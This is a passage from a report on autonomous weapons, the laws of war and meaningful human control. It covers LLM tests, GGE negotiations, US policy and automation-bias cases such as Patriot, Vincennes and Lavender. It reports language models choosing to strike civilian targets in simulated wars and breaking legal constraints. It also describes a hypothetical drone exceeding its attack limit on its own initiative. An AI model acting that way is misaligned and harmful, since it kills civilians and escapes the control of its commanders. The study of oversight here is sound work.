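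Arkin openly assumed accurate target discrimination in his research, and expected better sensors to justify the assumption. He replied to critics that the machine should hold fire when it is uncertain, and that it need only do better than human soldiers, which he thought possible. He also proposed using such machines only alongside troops and for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the Korean DMZ.

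Holding fire under uncertainty is a good rule, but it doesn't stop a machine from firing when it misidentifies a target with high confidence. Restricting the machine to narrow missions is a better answer, at least in the DMZ, although keeping civilians out already protects them there and a governor would add little. Room clearing is a strange mission to include, because soldiers searching houses are quite likely to meet frightened families.

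### Testing language models on the rules of war

Large language models seem to offer a way around some of these problems. They can process a written order without anyone converting it into logic, and can use context that a list of prohibitions leaves out. Several groups have tested whether models follow the rules when advising on attacks or planning them.

The results depend heavily on how the models are tested. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 requests for help violating IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused over 98%. GPT-4o did much worse when Drinkall let it choose its own targets. He ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 with each of three models. In each war, the same model controlled six imaginary countries, and each country could take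 up to three actions from a list of 30 on each of 14 turns.

GPT-4o attacked at least one civilian target in about a third of its runs, compared with 16.7% for Google's Gemini-2.5 and 66.7% for Meta's LLaMA-3.1. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, since half the actions on the list were strikes. He had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old.

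The list explicitly identified its civilian targets, which included a hospital and a refugee camp. A simple program that deleted those entries would have prevented all of these civilian strikes, regardless of the model's output. That is a good argument for keeping fixed limits outside the model. Battlefield targets don't come with labels, however, so such a program would have the same difficulty as Arkin's governor.

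*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios included human shields, protected sites and military targets next to civilian ones. Each model proposed a plan, and the benchmark measured how often it complied with the legal constraints that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 92.0%, so even the best model broke a constraint about one time in twelve. The large models all scored at least 75.6%, while the three small ones scored between 31.0% and 38.5%.

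The small models matter because a drone that has lost its link can use only a model that fits on board. They were also slow, taking between 17 and 31 seconds on average to reach a decision on a gaming laptop, although the researchers considered five seconds the limit for urgent tactical use. Compressing the models made them somewhat faster but much less lawful. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% when the researchers stored its weights with 4 bits each instead of 16. Two of the three small models date from 2024, so better ones may now exist, but the more recent Qwen3.5-4B reached only 38.5% compliance before compression.

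Models mostly broke the rules because they didn't notice that a legal constraint applied. When five models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Poor information also made their plans worse. Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the information with conflicting reports. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction, contrary to the duty to verify a target.

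Three of the nine language models under test also did the grading, and they came first, second and fourth for compliance. Those rankings may reflect their quality, but human experts should repeat the grading before anyone relies on the exact scores.

To check the model judges, Li and colleagues compared the verdicts of five models with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. The models matched the experts 88.9% of the time when they used a checklist written by specialists in military law, and 71.1% when they judged without it. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that language models are better at applying specific written tests than at general legal judgement. Specialists still had to do the difficult work of turning proportionality into a checklist.

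### A drone order, line by line

Suppose a commander sends a reusable drone to hunt armoured vehicles. It carries four small missiles, a daylight camera and an infrared camera, and the enemy may jam its radio. The table shows an order for this mission written as settings for the drone. The order and the numbers are invented.

| Line of the order | Setting in the drone | What the translation loses |
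| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack only between 05:00 and 09:00. | The weapons lock outside these hours. | Almost nothing, but the setting takes no account of a ceasefire at 07:00. |
| Attack only between the river and the railway. | The drone and its target must both be inside a boundary on the map. | Knowledge of who has entered the area since the planners drew the boundary. |
| Attack enemy tanks and armoured personnel carriers. | The classifier accepts these two classes. | The word "enemy", if both sides use the same models. |
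| Identify the target positively. | Both cameras must give a score of at least 0.9 in 30 successive frames. | Everything a soldier knows that isn't in the pictures. |
| Spare crews who are surrendering. | No attack if the software detects raised hands or an open hatch. | Other signals of surrender, and many lawful targets, because crews often drive with a hatch open. |
| Stay 300 metres away from hospitals and schools. | No attack inside a circle around each listed building. | Any clinic that isn't on the list. |
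| Do not cause excessive civilian harm. | No attack if more than two people who are not visibly armed are within 50 metres. | Civilians indoors, the value of the target and the act of weighing one against the other. |
| Attack no more than two vehicles without new approval. | A counter locks the weapons after two launches. | Almost nothing, unless a third vehicle is about to kill friendly troops. |
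| Return when ordered. | An abort command, and an automatic return after ten minutes without a link. | Up to ten minutes in which nobody can stop an attack. |

The commander can recover some of what is lost by tightening the simpler settings. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so even a perfect T-72 classifier can't distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. If the commander keeps friendly armour out of the area between the river and the railway, restricting the drone's attacks to that area also restricts them to enemy tanks. But friendly tanks can't use that ground until the drone has returned.

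No such substitute exists for excessive harm, and the setting in the table is too strict in some cases and too permissive in others. Suppose a tank is shelling a crowded town while three unarmed people shelter near it. A commander might lawfully attack, but the drone will not, because three exceeds its limit. If the tank is parked with its crew asleep and two farmers are walking past, a commander would probably wait a few minutes for them to leave. The drone fires at once, because two is within its limit and no setting makes it wait.

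The drone could also stay within every setting and still break the order. Suppose that at 06:40 it finds a tank inside the boundary, 400 metres from the nearest school, and the tank scores 0.93 on both cameras for 30 frames. Nobody is in sight. The crew has turned the turret backwards to surrender but is staying inside with the hatches closed because of shelling nearby. No setting covers turret direction, so the drone launches a missile. An engineer could add a rule for reversed turrets after the investigation, but enemy crews who learned of it could then drive into battle with their turrets reversed to avoid being attacked.

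## What counts as meaningful human control

In the last example, the commander chose the hours, the area, the kinds of vehicle and the number of attacks, and he could recall the drone as long as its radio worked. But nobody looked at the tank before the missile hit it. Whether a person controlled that attack depends on what control requires, which diplomats, campaigners and philosophers have argued about since 2013, mostly under the name "meaningful human control".

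Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British government policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. The group asked them to explain what this meant and proposed requiring meaningful human control over each attack. It included the word "meaningful" because "human control" could otherwise describe someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon will hit.

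The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly in the treaty talks, but the GGE now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command*. Campaigners noticed the change, and for the GGE's final session UNODA, the UN disarmament office, listed a side event on human control whose title ended with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

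### What a person must know, decide and be able to stop

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed Article 36's idea of meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, had already proposed stricter conditions, and the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed looser ones in 2015.

| Account | What a person must know | What a person must decide | What a person must be able to stop | When |
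| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharkey | The full situation in the target area, including any changes | Whether attacking this target is necessary and appropriate, with time to think | The attack, quickly | Until the strike |
| Roff and Moyes | The aim, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate | Each individual attack | The attack, if there is time to act | Before launch and, where possible, afterwards |
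| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough about the target, weapon and context to judge the attack lawful | To use the weapon, consciously and with this information | Nothing specific, though design, testing and training must make control effective | Mainly at launch |

These accounts lead to different conclusions about Phalanx. An officer can't deliberate about a missile that is ten seconds away, so the gun's automatic mode fails Sharkey's conditions taken literally, though he has treated automatic defences against incoming missiles as a separate class. The mode can meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard, because a crew that knows what is flying near the ship can make an informed decision to switch the gun on. They also point out that soldiers have long fired weapons at places they couldn't see, and they see no reason to demand more control over an autonomous weapon than over artillery.

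Whether the commander has meaningful control over the drone hunting tanks between the river and the railway depends on when that control is assessed. Horowitz and Scharre could accept his control if he had good reason at launch to think that everything the drone might attack would be a lawful target. Sharkey could not, because nobody considered the particular tank it attacked. Roff and Moyes would probably ask how large the area was and how long the drone searched it. If the commander last checked the area at 05:00 and the missile hits at 08:40, his decision rests on information that is by then three hours and 40 minutes old. A time limit therefore partly substitutes for a supervisor by limiting how outdated that information can become.

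Hepworth and colleagues, following earlier work by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund, find four elements that most definitions of meaningful human control share. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening. Engineers have to test the system until its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and someone has to be accountable for it from design to retirement.

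How much an operator must understand is also disputed. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign coalition delivered to the GGE in March, describes users' "functional understanding" of a system as a key part of control. That is a reasonable standard. If a system tends to mistake harvesters for tanks, its operator needs to know that, but he doesn't need to know the weights in its neural network, which would be of no use to him.

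### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers in Delft, offered a more general account in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines.

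*Tracking* requires the system, which includes the machine and the people and procedures around it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to test this is to change a relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes. If the commander wants to destroy enemy tanks but spare crews who surrender, the attack should go ahead when a crew is fighting and stop when the crew surrenders.

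*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An army can't meet this condition by giving the weapon to a conscript who knows how it works but doesn't know that he will be held responsible for its effects.

A moored sea mine explodes when a hull strikes it. The navy that laid it wants to sink enemy warships and spare hospital ships, fishing boats and neutral merchant ships. The mine fails the tracking condition badly because it responds only to contact, so it will explode against any of these ships, even after the war has ended. It can pass the tracing condition, at least at first, because the officer who laid it knew what it would do and that he would be responsible. Mines from both world wars still lie in the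 Baltic Sea, but they no longer pass this condition because the officers who laid them are dead.

A navy can improve tracking without changing the mine's trigger. It can publish the position of the minefield, send patrol boats to warn civilian ships away, or connect the mines to a shore station that can switch them off. Treaty law has required something similar since 1907, when the Eighth Hague Convention banned unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A mine triggered by the engine noise of a particular class of warship also improves tracking somewhat, though it can't detect that the ship's crew has surrendered.

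Having an operator approve every drone strike can give less control than it seems to. Suppose the operator gets ten seconds and a still picture labelled "tank, 0.84". The picture doesn't show that the turret has just turned backwards or that a hatch is opening. He would approve the strike whether or not the crew was surrendering, so his approval does nothing to make the system respond to surrender. With live video and a minute to watch it, he might well notice the signs.

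Tracing can fail here too. The operator may think that 0.84 means an 84% chance of a tank. The engineer knows it doesn't, but may have no idea where the army is flying the drone or who lives there. Each understands part of what could go wrong, but the condition requires a person who understands both the weapon and its likely effects. Training the operator could solve this, or the commander's staff could include someone with the engineer's knowledge.

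One mistaken strike doesn't prove that a system fails the tracking condition. A person who usually responds to good reasons sometimes misreads the facts, and so does a team operating a drone. To find out whether a weapon tracks surrender, someone would have to examine many attacks, some on crews that surrendered and some on crews that didn't.

Whether a weapon is under meaningful human control depends partly on which reasons it must respond to. A weapon that massacres a village on a commander's orders responds perfectly to the commander's own reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude this case by requiring *moral* reasons, but people then have to agree on what those are. Almost everyone agrees that a surrendering crew should live, but far fewer would agree on how many civilian deaths destroying a particular bridge could justify.

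The account is also more permissive than many campaigners would like, because a weapon could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it. For most targets, that is a distant possibility. No known machine can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a person must either do this during the attack or send the weapon only where the question is unlikely to arise, such as against a warship far from other traffic.

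### The control measures in the GGE texts

The diplomats took a more practical approach. The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS doesn't define "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It declares such control necessary for compliance with international law and then lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- *Chain of command.* The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command and control. A human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
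- *Limits on the operation.* The people responsible for the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To that end they restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out by itself.
- *No self-modification of the mission.* The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
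- *Deactivation.* People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- *Perimeter.* The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Most of these measures apply before launch. Deactivation is the main exception, but its wording is "and/or", so a munition that nobody can recall could comply by destroying itself when it runs out of fuel. The measures don't require anyone to approve the individual target or watch the attack. The drone that killed the surrendering tank crew could probably have met all five if its commander had made a proper legal assessment before he sent it.

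A stronger version from November 2024 would have prohibited states from employing LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the group's chair, In den Bosch, had also moved the phrase from the section on existing humanitarian law to the one on obligations specific to LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move makes it easier for a state to argue that the requirement is a new proposal rather than an existing duty.

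The last measure is also open to interpretation. The ICRC cites it as a limit to military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, but the December text contains only the words "military objects", which might include a civilian bus carrying soldiers. The limit was no longer in the draft by July 2026.

The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 kept a requirement of human judgement and control. According to the United Nations transcript of In den Bosch's presentation a week later, it also specifies how people exercise that control and includes "relevant measures". Three of the December measures seem to have survived in some form:

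- The chain of command was still in the draft of 3 September, when Armenia's delegate welcomed it, as the United Nations transcript of that day records.
- In den Bosch explained at the same meeting that part of the paragraph on control essentially followed the GGE's 2023 report. In that report, states had already agreed to limit target types, duration, area and scale when necessary.
- The rule about changing the mission was evidently still there on the last evening. Türkiye's delegate stated then that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised, according to the United Nations transcript.

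Human Rights Watch reports that the final version narrowed the legal basis from international law as a whole to IHL and cut the mention of ethical considerations, the references to design and development, and the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

The loss of the predictability requirement probably matters most for control, because a commander can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. The ICRC's August working paper had called the requirement essential and linked it to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The adopted text partly makes up for the loss by requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But In den Bosch had weakened this wording on 3 September because, he explained, it is difficult to ensure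 that someone actually understands. A clear manual could satisfy the new version even if no operator had read it.

States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye put on record that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant, direct control. Russia's delegate called human control an important element of compliance but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. The report isn't binding, and in November the review conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

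### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has used its own standard since 2012, before Article 36 published its paper. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by the news agency AP. Unlike "meaningful human control", this wording requires judgement instead of control, and the judgement concerns the use of force, not each action of the weapon.

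American officials told the GGE in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level of judgement can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without steering it or approving each target.

The directive's "appropriate" standard has the advantage of treating Phalanx differently from a drone over a town, but it sets no minimum. An official who thinks two seconds of human attention is appropriate for a certain weapon doesn't contradict the directive, although he may still have to persuade the reviewers who approve new weapons.

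In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It also envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop, and says the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

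The same document warns that relying too much on AI without human oversight creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the new chapter, which is about the future, but it is hard to reconcile with Phalanx unless "AI" excludes the older software in such guns.

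Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, AP reports. But he said humans would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". His condition is close to tracking, since it concerns whether the results match human intentions and leaves open whether anyone approves the individual target.

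President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, and it was due in September. No new version seems to have been published, so the 2023 wording is still the known standard. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

There is some disagreement about how much the directive needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating it over rewriting it completely, arguing that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Anthropic, an American AI company whose models the Pentagon uses, sought a firmer limit by contract, asking for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use the technology in any way the Pentagon considered lawful, and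 the dispute ended up in court.

### Vagueness

Critics complain that nobody has defined "meaningful", so any government can claim to comply. The GGE's substitute, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", has the same problem. Reaching Critical Will records that delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025, more than a decade after the discussion began.

Defenders can reply that the laws of war are full of open terms that soldiers already apply, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. An exact rule could easily be worse. A treaty requiring that operators have at least thirty seconds to consider each target would ban Phalanx, yet thirty seconds might be far too short when a drone is following a man through a city.

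That is a good reason to avoid a single number, but a general phrase needs some concrete minimum measures attached to it. Open terms usually become clearer as courts and armies apply them to known cases, but governments keep most weapon settings and rules of engagement secret, so outsiders rarely learn what a state considered meaningful or appropriate. The ICRC asked states in August 2026 to preserve the "current level of detail" in the GGE's list, and the reactions to the final report suggest why. Human Rights Watch considers the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, whereas Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that it adds nothing to existing law.

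### Control earlier in the targeting process

Others object that the debate focuses too much on the last few seconds before an attack. Ekelhof argued in 2019 that armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process. A pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without seeing the building below, relying on analysts who studied it, lawyers who reviewed the attack and a commander who approved it. Campaigners who look only at the pilot will miss the control these other people exercised.

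Hepworth and colleagues apply a similar argument to responsibility. They say that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous weapon, and that it is therefore wrong to describe its attacks as if no one had decided anything.

The objection works well for the bomb, because the analysts examined the same building that the bomb hits. When a drone searches an area for enemy lorries, the earlier decisions concern lorries in general and the area as it was when people made them. Nobody has examined the particular lorry that the drone finds, and it may be carrying flour. The objection is therefore most convincing for weapons sent against a target that people have already identified, and the GGE's definition largely excludes those weapons.

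A long process can also weaken control. The analyst may expect the lawyer to notice a mistake, while the lawyer relies on the analyst's facts and the commander relies on both. Tracing helps here because it requires one person who understands the weapon and its probable effects well enough to answer for the attack. Most armies could give this role to the commander who orders the launch, but he would need the time and training to question what the others tell him.

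### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, Australian specialists in robotics and defence, want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They think control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy, since there is little point in building a machine that can act alone and then requiring someone to direct it. An enemy can also jam the link that control depends on, and waiting for a person gives up the machine's advantage in speed.

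Their model is *mission command*, a leadership style that began in the Prussian army and is now NATO's official philosophy. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risk. Subordinates then decide how to carry it out and may use their initiative when circumstances change.

They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The message to the commander doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

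Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative one would want from a good soldier. It is hard to object here, because everyone wants to save the wounded man and a poor choice of route would probably cause a delay of only a few minutes. But suppose the armed drone from the earlier example has used up its limit of two attacks when its radio fails and a third tank appears. Another attack would serve the commander's purpose of stopping enemy armour, so a drone that reasoned like the vehicle might launch a third missile. The GGE's rule against changing the mission is meant to prevent such an attack.

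The comparison with soldiers has limits that Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge. They adopt an earlier assessment by the researcher Bunker that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. They also warn that soldiers may mistake a programming quirk for friendship, for example when a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because its software gives too much weight to familiar data.

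Hepworth and colleagues answer that a commander can still have confidence in a machine, based on training, testing and certification before the mission and regular reports during it. That is sensible, but most definitions of meaningful human control already include reliable systems and trained operators. Confidence seems sharply different from control mainly because they define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. That definition fits Sharkey's account fairly well, but not tracking and tracing or the GGE's measures, neither of which requires continuous supervision.

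Responsibility is another weak point for Hepworth and colleagues, who want to secure accountability at the level of the whole military unit, through its norms and established doctrine. Naming the unit would not satisfy a court that asks who is answerable for the third missile. Within their own theory, the commander is a better answer, because the Australian doctrine they use assigns responsibility and accountability to commanders. But he could fairly object that he had set a limit of two attacks and the drone exceeded it.

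An earlier version of the idea avoids much of this trouble. S. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, modeled it on the documents in which patients state in advance what treatment they would accept if they became unconscious. A commander would similarly specify in advance which actions a machine may take in various situations. Such a directive might require the drone to start no new attack after losing its link and to fly home. The commander would then have decided what happens when he can't intervene, and the drone would not have to predict what he would have wanted.

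## How human supervisors perform in practice

Most accounts of human control rely on a person who notices that the machine is wrong and stops it. That person needs enough time to look, some information that doesn't come from the machine, a workload light enough to allow checking, and the authority to refuse.

All of this takes a lot of staff time. If a proper check of one target takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 25 people a full working week. At a minute each, one person could check them all in about 17 hours, but a minute is hardly enough to open a second source. A reviewer's refusal also has to stop the response. In Baltimore County, armed police came even though reviewers had cancelled the alert about a bag of crisps within two minutes.

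A rough formula shows how these needs interact. Let e be the share of a machine's proposed targets that are wrong, c the share of proposals that the supervisor really checks, and d the chance that a real check exposes a mistake:

share of proposals that are wrong and still get through = e × (1 − c·d)

If 10% of the machine's proposals are wrong, and a supervisor checks half of them and catches 60% of the mistakes he looks at, 7% of all proposals are wrong but still approved. With three such supervisors working independently, the figure is about 3.4% (10% × 0.7³). But if all three consult the same outdated database that misled the machine, they will catch almost none of the mistakes it causes, and the extra approvals will add almost no protection against them.

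Automation bias, which lowers c, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which the user follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a computer, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

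### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can engage aircraft and ballistic missiles, either with the crew's approval or automatically. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both of the aircraft's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the coded identification query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

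The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it blamed a combination of other faults. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup mode. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had to communicate through a neighbouring unit and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to spot a false alarm. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

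So a person approved this attack, but had nothing to compare the machine's label with except an unanswered query.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre reconstructs the accident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby. The battery's screen then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with each other. The crew received an order to make the launchers ready. Apparently no one intended this as an order to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit White's aircraft, which happened to be flying nearby.

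In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the two accidents to a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid triggered the cascade, and organisational habits that favoured the automatic settings made it worse.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, came to a similar view in 2005. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The task force wanted new software, displays and training so that operators could be more involved.

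John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the accidents, doubted that more involvement alone would help. People are bad at staying alert while watching a system that is nearly always right. An American general described the job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the USS Vincennes had better data than the Patriot crews but misread it. The Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and displays them to the crew. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

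Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. According to the tapes, the aircraft was climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported a fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The crew of USS Vincennes probably began to misidentify Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 because one operator left his cursor on the airport after the Airbus had taken off. The cursor picked up a military code, most likely from an aircraft on the ground, and he reported a possible F-14 fighter. A colleague calling out the plane's altitude then reported that it was descending, but the ship's tapes show no descent. Another sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it; it had left 27 minutes late. The inquiry called this process "scenario fulfillment", meaning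 that people unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and Iraqi missiles had hit USS Stark the year before. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide after he learned of the possible threat.

The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and it mainly blamed stress, fixation on the task and the unconscious distortion of data. The displays made it harder to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens showed no altitude, and the small ones gave it only as a number, so operators had to remember earlier readings. Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking American officer, recommended improving the displays. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which ran its own inquiry, cited radio problems. American warships could not listen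 to civilian air traffic control, and they sent most of their warnings on a military frequency that the Airbus could not receive.

Before the shootdown, Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's climb and civilian code, but people had to work out from these facts that it was an airliner. Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and tracking the same plane, concluded that it was no threat, so the information was good enough for a calmer person to get it right.

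### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports can't establish how often supervisors make such mistakes, because nobody investigates the many occasions when they judge correctly. Experiments can measure the error rate, but only for simplified tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training", and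 whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right at random half the time, so it would have contradicted about half of all first answers. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their answer in nearly half of those cases.

The model predicts that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switch after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it. The 16% figure is the least certain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

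Other influences were also small. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice when the pictures were harder, and 1.7 points more often when the researchers had said the AI was well tested. Each additional correct answer during practice made switching about one point less likely. All the measured factors together explained less than 2% of the variation, so an army could not use them to predict which operators will defer to a machine.

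Switching an answer after advice from an AI is not necessarily automation bias, because good advice should lead people to correct wrong answers. The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues separates the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants had enough visual information to check the AI's advice, the civilians followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

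The cadets also changed their answers less often overall. The paper reports rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in its summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its discussion. In both sets, the cadets' rate is roughly 40% lower. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

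Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right when practising, while the civilians got 52%, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The civilians had also done the task three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. If skill at the task is what protects people, lessons about AI will help an operator less than practice in telling a Tornado from a missile. The study also did not test cadets who were tired, frightened or under fire.

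Reliable machines can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As a machine improves, its users check it less and are then poorly prepared for its rare mistakes.

Errors of omission can be frequent. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with only the gauges responded correctly to 97% of the important events. Those who also had a computerised aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them, even though their gauges were working.

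### Lavender

A disputed case of human supervision in war is Israel's use of Lavender, a system that reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, six unnamed intelligence officers claimed in a report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also claimed that the army let officers treat its output almost as if it were a human decision. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man.

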